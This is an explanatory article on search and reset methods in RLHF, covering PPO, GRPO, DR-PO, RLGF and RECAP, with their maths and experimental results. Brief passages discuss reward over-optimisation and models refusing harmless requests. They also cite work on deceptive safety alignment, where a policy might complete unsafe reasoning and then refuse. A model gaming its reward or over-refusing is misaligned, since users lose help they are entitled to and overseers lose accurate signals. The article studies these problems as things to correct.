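# Search and Reset Methods in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback

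## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, and what resets and search add

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons between answers. It suits tasks such as summarising an article or giving advice, where a person can tell which of two answers is better but would struggle to write down a rule for it. Developers first fit a second model, the reward model, to the comparisons, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The usual algorithms for that last step sample whole answers from the user's prompt and make the high-scoring ones more likely. A reset changes the starting point, so that a training sample begins from a partly written answer instead of from the prompt alone. Search adds a step when the model answers, generating several candidates, comparing them and returning one.

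RLHF is now one component of post-training, the work that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) lists it alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the latter, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a final answer with the correct one or running unit tests. The mathematics below applies to both kinds of reinforcement learning, since only the source of the reward differs.

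### From demonstrations to a reward model

The recipe took its familiar form in 2022, when *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. In this step, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict each demonstration one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The resulting model is called the SFT policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to the available actions, which here are the possible next tokens.

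The contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. To turn comparisons into a numerical score, most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the two scores:

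P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Under this formula, a response has a 50% chance of being preferred when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by one point, and 88% when it leads by two. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the preferences people expressed as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so the comparisons don't determine the zero point. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the human demonstrations scored zero on average.

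The fitted score only estimates the true reward, which is the quality people would judge the answer to have. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with about 70% accuracy. Even so, contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained with the full procedure to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

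### The objective and its optimum

A policy that chased the score alone would drift towards answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where the score means little. The third step therefore maximises the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT policy, here written π₀:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over answers sampled from the new policy π. It is zero when the two policies agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. Besides the limited range over which the reward model is accurate, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason for the penalty, which is that it keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

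For a given prompt this problem has an exact solution, and *EXACT* (2026) derives it in a few lines. Treat the probability of each answer as a separate variable, add a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative to zero:

r(x, y) − β · [log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + 1] + λ = 0

Solving for π(y|x) gives the SFT probability times exp(r(x, y)/β), times a constant that is the same for every answer. So the optimum is

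π⋆(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers. The objective is strictly concave, which makes this the only maximum.

For example, a prompt might have two possible answers, a worse one with a reward of 0 and a better one with a reward of 1. The SFT policy gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy multiplies each probability by exp(reward/β), then divides by the total. The worse answer's weight stays at 0.9, since exp(0) is 1, while the better answer's weight rises to 0.739, since exp(2) is about 7.39. Dividing by the total of 1.639 gives the better answer a probability of about 0.45. The optimal policy still gives the worse answer more than half the time because of the penalty for diverging from the SFT policy. Always giving the better answer would earn a reward of 1 at a divergence of 2.30 nats,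 for an objective of −0.15. The objective is 0.10 for the SFT policy and 0.25 for the optimal policy. With β at 0.1, the better answer's optimal probability would rise above 0.999.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that as β approaches zero, the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers among those that the reference policy supports. The optimum is limited to supported answers because multiplication cannot raise a probability of zero. It also raises small probabilities slowly. If the better answer in the example had started at 0.0001, it would have ended near 0.0007. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) interprets the formula as a form of Bayesian updating, with the SFT policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

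The closed form identifies the best policy but gives no practical way to sample from it. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens. Training algorithms instead work from sampled answers and only approximate the optimum. They cannot directly reinforce an answer that is never sampled, however high its reward.

### Generation as a decision process

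Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, a rule for which state comes next, and a reward. For a language model, the state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the answer tokens written so far. The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the prefix. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026), the reward is zero until the model emits the token that ends the answer, and the reward at that step is the score of the whole answer. A rollout is a continuation that the policy samples from a prefix to the end of the answer.

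Three quantities measure how an unfinished answer is going:

- The value V(s) is the reward to expect if the policy completes the answer from prefix s.
- Q(s, a) is the reward to expect if the next token is a and the policy carries on from there.
- The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) compares that token with the policy's average choice.

Suppose a policy halfway through a math problem would reach the right answer 30% of the time, but 60% of the time after writing "substitute" as its next word. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no KL penalty, that word has an advantage of 0.3. A token's advantage is the change in value from one prefix to the next, because appending a token has only one possible outcome and intermediate steps give no reward.

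*CPGD* (2025) distinguishes this token-level process from a coarser, response-level one, in which the entire answer counts as a single action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out that classical RLHF mixes the two, since the reward model scores whole answers while the value function and the policy updates work token by token. Resetting to a partial answer is possible only in the token-level process, because the response-level one has no intermediate states. Search can operate at either level, by ranking finished answers or by comparing partial ones.

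### One iteration of PPO, and how GRPO simplifies it

InstructGPT used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO for simulated robots and Atari games, well before anyone applied it to chat assistants.

Each RLHF iteration begins with a batch of prompts. The current policy generates an answer to each, and the training program records the probability of every token as it is sampled. The reward model scores the finished answers. The program also subtracts a KL penalty from each token's reward. This penalty is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the SFT model. It applies to every token, while the reward model's score is added only at the end of the answer.

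Next come the advantages. A second network, the learned value function, predicts the reward still to come from each prefix. For the token at step t the program computes

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that step (PPO's general form also allows a discount on later rewards). It then adds up the δ's from that token onwards, usually with shrinking weights, to estimate the advantage. A token that leads to a better outcome than the value function predicted comes out positive.

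The last stage changes the policy. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its recorded one. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where the clip function holds ρ between the two limits and ε is typically 0.2. If a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage, raising it beyond 0.12 brings no further gain. With a negative advantage there is nothing to gain from going below 0.08. The limits allow several passes over the same samples without a destructively large update. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, against −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The value function learns from the same batch by reducing its squared prediction error, after which the updated policy writes fresh answers and the cycle repeats. Clipping and the KL penalty are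 easy to confuse. Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one iteration, whereas the KL penalty charges for the total distance from the SFT policy.

The value function takes a lot of memory and compute because it is typically a network about as large as the policy. It is also hard to train well, because the reward model usually scores only the last token while the value function must predict accurately at every token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which removes the value function. The policy generates a group of answers to the same question, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments, and the group's average reward replaces the predicted value. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 16 of 64 answers receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0, the advantage is about 1.73 for each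 successful answer and about −0.58 for each failure. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

In its basic form, GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a correct solution gains probability along with the decisive step. If all 64 answers fail, all 64 advantages are zero and the question contributes nothing to learning from reward. DeepSeek nevertheless adopted the method for a much larger model, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Some recent work simplifies the method further. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), for example, omits the KL term and takes its rewards from a rule-based checker. Without the KL term, the closed-form optimum above no longer describes the target of training, but training still depends on what the policy happens to sample.

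### Resets, search and coverage

Both PPO and GRPO, as described, begin every training rollout at the prompt. Nothing in the decision process requires this. Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, contrast text generation with robotics control on exactly this point. To retry from the moment before a robot dropped a cup, someone would have to put the cup, the arm and everything else back where they were, which outside a simulator is usually impractical. A language model's state is a string of tokens, and the effect of adding another is known and always the same. Returning to a state therefore means feeding the partial answer back in and letting the policy continue. It needs no new equipment and no model of the environment, only the computation to read the prefix. (The convenience does depend on the state being nothing but text. A model that has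 sent an email partway through a task cannot unsend it by deleting tokens.)

A reset starts a rollout from a chosen prefix instead of from the prompt alone. The prefix may come from a dataset, another model, or one of the policy's own earlier attempts. The DR-PO algorithm, introduced in *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (Chang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), uses prefixes from a dataset. Resets change the policy's training data, but the scoring and the update can stay the same. After training, the model answers users in the usual way, with the usual amount of computation.

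Search acts later, generating and comparing several candidates, whole or partial, before returning one answer. The simplest version is best-of-N, which samples N complete answers and returns the one that the reward model scores highest. More elaborate versions compare partial answers as they are generated, and for these *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward* (2025) describes decoding as the token-level process above. Search alone doesn't change the model's parameters, so it must be repeated for every question, although developers can also train a model on the answers that its own search has found.

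How much either method can help depends on coverage, the probability that a policy or dataset gives to the answers or prefixes a better policy would produce. For example, suppose a proof needs an unusual opening, which the policy writes once in 10,000 attempts, and that the policy then completes the proof half the time. Sampling from the prompt finds the proof about once in 20,000 attempts, so searching over 64 samples will almost always miss it. After a reset to a prefix containing the opening, the policy succeeds half the time. However, someone or something has to supply that prefix, and training the policy to finish the proof does not by itself make it more likely to write the opening.

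Resets and search should both be compared with plain policy optimisation, which means PPO, GRPO or a similar method where every training rollout starts at the prompt and the trained model samples one answer when used. Either addition beats this baseline only if it achieves a higher true reward, as measured by people, a stronger scorer or a reliable check. A higher score from the reward model may only reflect over-optimisation, where the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. The comparison should also include computing power, because best-of-64 generates 64 answers for every one that a user sees, and the same computing power could have been used for more training.

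## Starting training rollouts from prefixes in a dataset

A rollout that starts partway through an answer needs an opening to continue from. In 2023, Chang and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with guided feedback (RLGF), which takes openings from a second language model, called the guide. RLGF uses only the guide's text, so the guide can be a commercial model accessed through an API or even a person. In 2024, Chang and a partly different team introduced DR-PO, which takes openings from a dataset of finished answers instead. On the same kind of summarisation task, DR-PO improved on PPO by much more than RLGF had.

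### Splitting an answer between two policies

In RLGF, one policy writes an answer to the prompt. The training program cuts that answer off at some point, and the same policy or another one writes the rest. The reward model scores the combined text. When the policy in training writes both parts, the procedure is ordinary PPO. The other algorithms in the framework differ in which part the guide policy writes.

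In PPO++, a guide policy begins a share β of the rollouts and the policy in training finishes them. The remaining rollouts are ordinary, and the value function, advantages and clipped update all work as in PPO. The guide's openings let the policy practise from prefixes that a better policy would often reach but the current one seldom does. Chang and colleagues set β to 0.2 in two of their tasks and to 0.6 in the third. They argue that the ordinary rollouts ensure PPO++ "never underperforms PPO", but this claim is too strong. Both kinds of rollout update the same network, and the guided ones use up part of a fixed budget, so unhelpful openings could leave the policy worse than one trained with PPO alone.

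AggreVaTeD, which adapts an imitation-learning algorithm from 2017, reverses the roles. The policy in training writes the opening and the guide completes it, so the value function estimates the reward the guide would earn from each prefix. Suppose the guide's completions from some prefix score 5.0 on average, but 5.4 when the next token is "because". That token has an advantage of 0.4, and training makes the policy more likely to write it. The policy can become better than the guide because it learns the best next token at every step where the guide might have picked a mediocre one. But the value function only estimates how well the guide would finish, so the policy learns to avoid openings that the guide completes badly, even if the policy could have completed them well itself.

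D²LOLS runs AggreVaTeD first and then switches to PPO++. The switch came after 20 of 100 training iterations on one task and 200 of 500 on another. An older algorithm, LOLS, blended the advantages under the guide and under the trained policy in every update, which can go wrong when they conflict. Suppose token A has an advantage of 1 if the guide finishes the text and −1 if the trained policy does, token B has the reverse, and token C has 0.2 in both cases. An equal blend favours C, which is not the best choice in either case. D²LOLS avoids this problem because the policy learns first from the guide's endings and then from its own.

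In all the RLGF experiments, the guide was the SFT model with nucleus sampling, which samples only from the most probable tokens, up to a set total probability. PPO also relies on the SFT model, so PPO++ had no extra source of information and the comparison was fair. But using the SFT model as the guide also meant that its openings resembled what the policy would have written at the start of training.

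### How DR-PO collects its training data

DR-PO changes only the way PPO gathers its rollouts. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Fit a reward model to human comparisons, and set the policy equal to the SFT policy.
2. Draw a prompt and a finished answer at random from the dataset.
3. Cut the answer at a random token and keep the part before the cut.
4. Let the current policy continue from that prefix until the answer ends.
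5. Score the complete answer with the reward model, and record the KL penalty for each generated token.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the batch is full, update the policy with PPO, and go back to step 2 with the new policy.

The published code implements step 3 as a filter on the model's output. Up to the cut, the filter sets the score of every token except the one in the dataset to minus infinity, which forces the sampler to copy the dataset answer. After the cut, it leaves the scores unchanged. A standard text-generation routine can therefore produce the rollouts, and Chang and colleagues say this takes the same amount of computation as PPO's rollouts. The code picks the cut point uniformly at random, copying at least one token and at most all but the last.

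Only the tokens after the cut enter the training batch. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which replays prefixes for reasoning and coding agents, explains that if the loss covered the whole answer, the copied tokens would receive the continuation's advantage. Training would then make an opening more or less likely because of how a different policy finished it.

In DR-PO's main experiments, every rollout began with a reset that copied at least one token. Because training left out the copied tokens, the policy was never trained directly on the first token of a summary. Its first tokens could change only indirectly, because the same network weights produce the tokens at every position.

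A Reddit post in the DR-PO paper's appendix shows what a reset looks like. A 22-year-old, five years into a relationship, has developed feelings for a friend who has a boyfriend. The girlfriend has found out, the couple have agreed to a week apart, and the poster cannot stop thinking about the friend. The human summary begins "long relationship; fell in love with an other person" and goes on to say that the poster admitted it and wishes the feeling would go away. Counting each word and punctuation mark as one token, a cut at token 8 leaves this prefix:

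*long relationship; fell in love with an*

Suppose the current policy continues the prefix with the invented text "attached friend; girlfriend knows; spending a week apart but can't stop thinking about them". The reward model gives the full summary 1.8, and the value function had predicted 1.0 at the cut. Ignoring the KL penalty, the continuation did 0.8 better than expected, so PPO makes its tokens more likely on the whole. In another rollout, the policy might write "ex, and now we have broken up", which is false. If that summary scores 0.3, the continuation's tokens tend to become less likely. Both summaries start with the same eight tokens, so the difference in score must come from the tokens after them.

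DR-PO does not use the rest of the human summary in this rollout. Supervised fine-tuning would train the model to predict "other person" after "an", whereas DR-PO lets the policy write anything and raises the probability of whatever the reward model scores well. On a later pass, the program might cut the same summary at token 3 or token 15, so many passes train the policy to write almost every part of a summary.

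### What resets to human summaries gained

Chang and colleagues ran their main DR-PO test on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. Its training set has about 117,000 posts. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, for both the policy and the reward model. They trained the policy with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. PPO and DR-PO used the same SFT model, reward model and training settings, and differed only in where the rollouts began.

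The table also includes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or any rollouts. The win rate is the share of 600 test posts for which GPT-4 chose the model's summary over the human one. Each figure is an average over three training runs that differ only in their random seed.

| Method | Win rate | Reward model score | KL from SFT policy |
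|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 31.6 ± 0.2% | −0.51 | – |
| DPO | 52.6 ± 0.4% | – | 37.33 |
| PPO | 62.3 ± 2.5% | 1.17 | 16.32 |
| DR-PO | 70.2 ± 1.7% | 1.52 | 16.84 |

DR-PO's win rate is 7.9 percentage points higher than PPO's. This gap is larger than the spread between seeds and well above the sampling error of about two points from judging 600 posts. The two policies ended up nearly the same distance from the SFT policy, so moving further from it doesn't explain DR-PO's higher score. When Chang and colleagues grouped the test summaries by KL divergence, DR-PO had the higher reward at most levels.

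Training on human openings did not seem to make the policy copy human phrasing. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with the human reference, was 33.68 for DR-PO and 33.73 for PPO.

Chang and colleagues also varied the share of rollouts that began with a reset, in runs with a single seed:

| Share of rollouts from a reset | Win rate | Reward model score | KL from SFT policy |
|---|---|---|---|
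| 0% (PPO) | 60.7% | 1.14 | 15.08 |
| 25% | 61.7% | 1.28 | 14.77 |
| 50% | 66.5% | 1.28 | 15.63 |
| 75% | 64.3% | 1.25 | 14.32 |
| 100% | 68.5% | 1.47 | 16.65 |

The win rate tends to rise with the share of resets, but the results come from one seed, so the details are uncertain. The one-point gain at 25% is smaller than the sampling error, and the dip at 75% may also be noise. The run with 100% resets moved furthest from the SFT policy, which could account for part of its higher reward score. The run at 75% is better evidence that resets themselves raise reward, because it scored higher than PPO while staying closer to the SFT policy.

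Chang and colleagues next applied the Reddit-trained policies to CNN and Daily Mail articles with no further training, to check whether resets had tied the policy too closely to Reddit summaries. GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to the human ones 12.0% of the time, compared with 8.5% for PPO, 6.0% for DPO and 10.5% for a model fine-tuned on news summaries. DR-PO also had a higher ROUGE-1 score than PPO, 29.53 against 23.62. Resets evidently did not damage transfer, but it is less certain that they improved it, because the paper does not report how these figures vary across seeds and GPT-4 preferred the human summary about nine times out of ten for every method.

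The last experiment used Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, with Pythia models of 125 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. Chang and colleagues report that over three seeds DR-PO achieved a higher win rate than SFT, DPO and PPO, and that PPO and DR-PO improved more than the other methods when model size increased from 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters. They chart these win rates without printing the numbers. The result suggests that DR-PO's advantage isn't limited to short summaries or to one model size.

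### The smaller gain from the guide's openings

RLGF's summarisation experiment used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with Llama2-13B-chat as the judge. Each method had one training run. Chang and colleagues also applied best-of-N search to each model, with N set to 8.

| Method | Win rate, one summary | Win rate, best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.29% | 47.60% |
| AggreVaTeD | 48.98% | 54.12% |
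| PPO | 54.25% | 57.53% |
| PPO++ | 55.01% | 60.30% |

With one summary per post, PPO++'s win rate was 0.76 points higher than PPO's. The test set has about 6,550 posts, so each win rate has a sampling error of roughly 0.6 points, which alone could easily explain the gap. Results also vary between training runs, and in the DR-PO experiments the spread across seeds for PPO was 2.5 points.

Best-of-8 widened the gap between PPO++ and PPO to 2.77 points, as PPO++ gained 5.3 points from the extra samples and PPO gained 3.3. Training from the guide's openings may have made PPO++'s summaries more varied, which would make the best of eight stand out more, but Chang and colleagues did not measure this. Without reinforcement learning, best-of-8 reached only 47.60%, below a single summary from either PPO or PPO++, so searching over eight samples did not make up for the missing training.

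AggreVaTeD beat its guide by almost 5 points but fell well short of PPO, which is consistent with a method that always assumes the guide will write the ending. Its settings are also less clear. The paper gives a β of 1.0 for AggreVaTeD on this task, which in AggreVaTeD's pseudocode would mean the guide writes both the opening and the ending. In the pseudocode for LOLS, β is the trained policy's share of the openings, which makes more sense here.

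The methods scored similarly on the two other RLGF tasks. On IMDB, where GPT-2 had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, PPO and PPO++ tied at a sentiment score of 0.97, up from 0.55 for the SFT model. The score comes from a classifier and can't exceed 1, so neither method could have scored much higher. D²LOLS also reached 0.97, while AggreVaTeD got 0.95 and LOLS 0.93.

In CommonGen, the model must write a sensible sentence using a few given concepts, such as "hockey", "rink" and "game". On CIDEr-D, a measure of similarity to human sentences, PPO++ scored 16.94 and PPO 16.91, with spreads of 0.53 and 0.29 over three seeds. D²LOLS scored highest, at 16.96, but its lead was well within the noise. It had a clearer lead on SPICE, another similarity measure, with 32.83 against 32.61 and spreads below 0.1. Chang and colleagues also compared prompts of three concepts with longer ones. In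 the text, they list PPO++ among the methods that narrowed the gap between easy and hard prompts, but in a figure caption they list it among those that didn't.

### Whether the gain came from resetting or from the human text

DR-PO has a theoretical guarantee that it can do at least as well as any policy its dataset covers. The proof assumes that the dataset consists of answers sampled from the SFT policy, but the TL;DR experiments reset to prefixes of human summaries. The proof also uses natural policy gradient, while the experiments use PPO, which only approximates it. So the experiments show that resetting to human prefixes can work, but they do not directly test the method in the theorem.

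The difference matters because human openings might help for a reason that has little to do with resets in general. They may mention details that the SFT model tends to leave out, or start with a construction it rarely uses. The SFT model trained on these summaries, but it may not often produce similar ones when sampling. PPO++ came closer to the theorem's setting because its openings came from the SFT model, and its gain was about a tenth of DR-PO's.

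That comparison is only suggestive, because RLGF used a different base model and judge, a reset share of 60% and a single seed. It also added a term to the objective that kept training every policy, including PPO's, on the human reference summaries, so PPO may have had less to gain from resets. Neither paper reports a cleaner test, which would run DR-PO twice on the same model, once with human openings and once with openings sampled from the SFT policy.

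Later work on reasoning with verifiable rewards suggests that the source of the opening matters. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), another model writes the opening, much as in PPO++. The paper attributes the benefit mainly to unfamiliar reasoning states, which move the trained model away from patterns it is already confident in, and much less to the openings being correct. If so, openings from the trained policy's own SFT model would be among the least useful, because they closely resemble what the policy already writes. Resetting also isn't enough by itself. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tested two reset methods, and one of them, RRPO, performed only about as well as GRPO.

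### The judge and the baseline

All of the summarisation win rates depend on the judgement of another language model, GPT-4. It was prompted to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence, and coverage is easier to achieve in a longer summary. For the post about the 22-year-old, for example, DR-PO's summary had 31 words against 19 in the human one, and stayed close to the post's wording. GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed, and criticised the human summary for leaving out that the girlfriend knew. Yet the human summary included "admitted it", which conveys much of the same thing. A longer, more literal summary may well be more useful to a reader, but the win rate doesn't show how much of DR-PO's lead people would agree with. GPT-4 also judged PPO's summaries, so a preference for length would distort the comparison only if DR-PO's summaries were longer than PPO's.

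The strength of the PPO baseline matters too. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces OpenAI's earlier summarisation work on the same data, using Pythia models that include the 2.8B size. It lists more than 20 implementation details, several of which can spoil a run without any obvious error. For instance, many programs also use the end-of-text token as padding. Training ignores padding, so the model never learns when to stop and often carries on past the end of its summary. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, makes token probabilities change from one pass to the next, which corrupts the ratios that PPO clips.

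DR-PO and PPO used the same settings, so a flaw of this kind would probably have affected both, though not necessarily equally. Huang and colleagues ran four seeds per model size and released their code and checkpoints, which would give anyone repeating the DR-PO comparison an independent baseline.

The experiments were also small in scale. They used GPT-J, from 2021, and Pythia, from 2023, and each DR-PO run fitted on four graphics cards. The summaries were at most about 50 tokens long. Current assistants write far longer answers, often after thousands of tokens of reasoning, and a random cut in such a text could land where nothing remains to be decided. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) addresses this by measuring a reference solution in surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability under the current model. A cut that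 leaves 40% of the surprisal leaves 40% of the difficulty of predicting the solution, however many tokens remain. The method then learns across many questions which percentage works best.

### Resets in later preference-based training

Searches of arXiv up to October 2026 found no independent replication or critique of DR-PO. Most later work on prefixes, including PrefixRL in *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), has focused on tasks with verifiable rewards. The most similar method in RLHF is RECAP, which Peng, Chen and colleagues introduced in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025). RECAP also starts rollouts from text that another model wrote, but that text is deliberately bad.

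RECAP trains models that write out their reasoning before they answer. For a harmful request, the prefix is the start of unsafe reasoning from a model with weak safety training. For a harmless request that sounds alarming, such as how to kill a Python process, the prefix is reasoning from a model that refuses too readily. The policy continues from the prefix, and the reward depends only on the request and the final answer. To earn a high reward, the policy has to correct the flawed reasoning it was given. As in DR-PO, the update covers only the tokens after the prefix.

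Peng and colleagues compared RECAP with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using the same 5,000 prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's outputs. They averaged the results over three runs. On a benchmark of harmful requests, 99.7% of the RECAP model's answers were safe, compared with 96.8% of the DAPO model's. When the testers inserted flawed reasoning, the shares were 98.7% and 79.2%. The RECAP model was also safer on disguised harmful requests with nothing inserted, scoring 88.8 against 72.9. It was more willing to help with harmless requests too, scoring 91.9 against 78.0 on one test of excessive refusal.

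Two further tests by Peng and colleagues seem to contradict DR-PO's results. Prefixes with safe reasoning led to worse results than no prefixes, whereas DR-PO gained from good human openings. Peng and colleagues suggest that the policy earned its reward by following the safe prefix, and so never learned to correct an unsafe one. Their training method, DAPO, may have added to the effect, because it discards any prompt for which every sampled answer scores well, and this is more likely after a safe opening. A good opening constrains a summary much less, because the policy still has to choose what to include, and its continuations can receive very different scores.

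The other test varied the share of prompts with a prefix. Safety was highest at intermediate shares and fell when every safety prompt had a prefix, because the model no longer learned to begin safe reasoning by itself. In DR-PO's single-seed runs, adding a prefix to every prompt worked best. The choice of cut point probably explains part of this difference. RECAP inserts a fixed length of reasoning, 500 words by default, so if every prompt has a prefix, the policy is never trained to write the start of the reasoning. DR-PO cuts at random points and sometimes leaves only a single copied token, so the policy has to write nearly the whole summary.

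Peng and colleagues chose to use prefixes for half of the prompts. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the same proportion and the same kind of misleading prefixes, but also rewards the reasoning that follows them. If the reward depended only on the final answer, a policy could complete an unsafe line of thought and then refuse.

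## Why resets can reach answers that sampling from the prompt misses

A policy can stop improving well before it is optimal, because a better answer may need two changes that raise the reward only when made together. Suppose a policy opens every proof with "By induction" and succeeds 40% of the time. Opening with "By contradiction" would always succeed if the right second step followed, but the policy gets that step wrong every time. Changing only the opening lowers the expected reward from 0.4 to 0, and changing only the second step has no effect because the policy never writes the opening that leads to it. Rollouts from the prompt therefore give no reason to change either one.

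Resetting to "By contradiction" lets the policy learn the right second step, even though the opening has an advantage of −0.4 at the prompt. The policy's value from that prefix is 0, and the right second step leads to a reward of 1, so the step has an advantage of 1. Once the policy has learned it, the opening's advantage at the prompt rises to 0.6.

### The restart-distribution bound

Kakade and Langford analysed this problem in 2002 with an algorithm called conservative policy iteration. It picks a random state from the policy's rollouts, takes a random action there, and lets the policy finish. From many such trials it estimates Q, the expected reward after each action, and builds a greedy policy that always takes the action with the highest estimate. The new policy follows the greedy one with a small probability α and the old one otherwise. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model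 Reasoning* gives the guarantee as

J(new) − J(old) ≥ αHA − ½α²H³R

where H is the number of steps, R is the largest possible reward per step, and A is the greedy policy's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits. The subtracted part allows for the new policy visiting different states, where the advantage estimates may not hold. The right-hand side is largest at α = A/(H²R), which guarantees a gain of A²/(2HR). With 20 steps, R = 1 and A = 0.1, α is 0.00025 and so is the guaranteed gain. The steps are tiny, but the policy keeps improving for as long as A stays clearly above zero. PPO's clipping is a cruder way of keeping each update small.

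The process stops when no large one-step improvement remains in the states that the rollouts visit. Whether the final policy is any good depends on which states those are, as the proof example illustrates. In their 2023 paper on RLGF, Chang and colleagues restate the relevant bound for a policy that starts half its rollouts at the prompt and half at prefixes written by a guide. If the best one-step improvement, averaged over the states visited, is at most ε, then

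V(optimal) − V(policy) ≤ O(H² · max[d⋆(s)/d_g(s)] · ε)

Here d⋆(s) is how often the optimal policy visits prefix s, and d_g(s) is how often the guide does. If the optimal policy visits a prefix in 20% of its answers and the guide visits it in 2%, the ratio is 10. The bound uses the largest ratio over all prefixes, so a single prefix that the optimal policy visits and the guide never does makes the bound infinite. The guide doesn't have to finish its answers well, as long as it reaches the prefixes that the optimal policy visits.

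The H² comes from two separate effects. One factor of H arises because the gap between two policies is a sum of advantages over H steps. The other arises because a rollout from a restart prefix spends only one of its steps there, so a large missed improvement at that prefix can look up to H times smaller in the average. For 50-token answers with a ratio of 10, guaranteeing a gap below 0.1 would require an ε of about 0.000004, even ignoring the constant hidden in the O, and nobody could verify that in practice. The bound is much more useful for identifying what matters than for predicting how well a particular policy will do.

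If every rollout starts at the prompt, the restart distribution puts no weight on any later prefix, and the bound gives no guarantee. Plain policy optimisation may still succeed, because its own rollouts may visit the right prefixes. AggreVaTeD's guarantee uses a weaker benchmark, comparing the policy with the guide, whereas the restart bound compares it with the best possible policy.

PPO also differs from the theory in how it tries new tokens. Conservative policy iteration samples actions uniformly, and the number of samples it needs grows in proportion to the number of actions, which for a language model is the size of the vocabulary. PPO samples tokens from the policy, so it might never try "By contradiction" at the prompt, even after it had learned the second step from a reset.

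### What DR-PO's theorem guarantees

DR-PO's analysis goes further than the restart bound because it includes the errors of a learned reward model. Chang and colleagues compare the trained policy with a target policy, which can be any policy that satisfies their coverage conditions. With high probability, the target's true reward exceeds the trained policy's by at most the sum of three errors:

| Source of error | Size | What reduces it |
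|---|---|---|
| Reward model | (√C_TR + √C_SFT) · ε_reward | More human comparisons |
| Value estimates | 2H√C_ST · ε_value | More rollouts per update |
| Optimisation | 2H^1.5 · r_max · log C_ST / √T + βH log C_ST | More updates T, smaller KL coefficient β |

C_TR, C_ST and C_SFT measure coverage. C_TR is the largest ratio of the target policy's probability of a complete answer to the SFT policy's. C_ST is the same ratio for a prefix and its next token. C_SFT applies to the policies that training might produce, and is the largest ratio among all policies within a certain KL divergence of the SFT policy.

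The reward-model error, ε_reward, falls with the square root of the number of comparisons. It also depends on the range of rewards, because the size of a very large difference is hard to infer from people's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better of two answers more than 99% of the time when the rewards differ by five points. A constant κ in the error is about 5 if rewards can differ by at most one point, and about 150 if they can differ by up to five. The number of comparisons needed for a given error is proportional to κ², so the wider range needs roughly 870 times as many.

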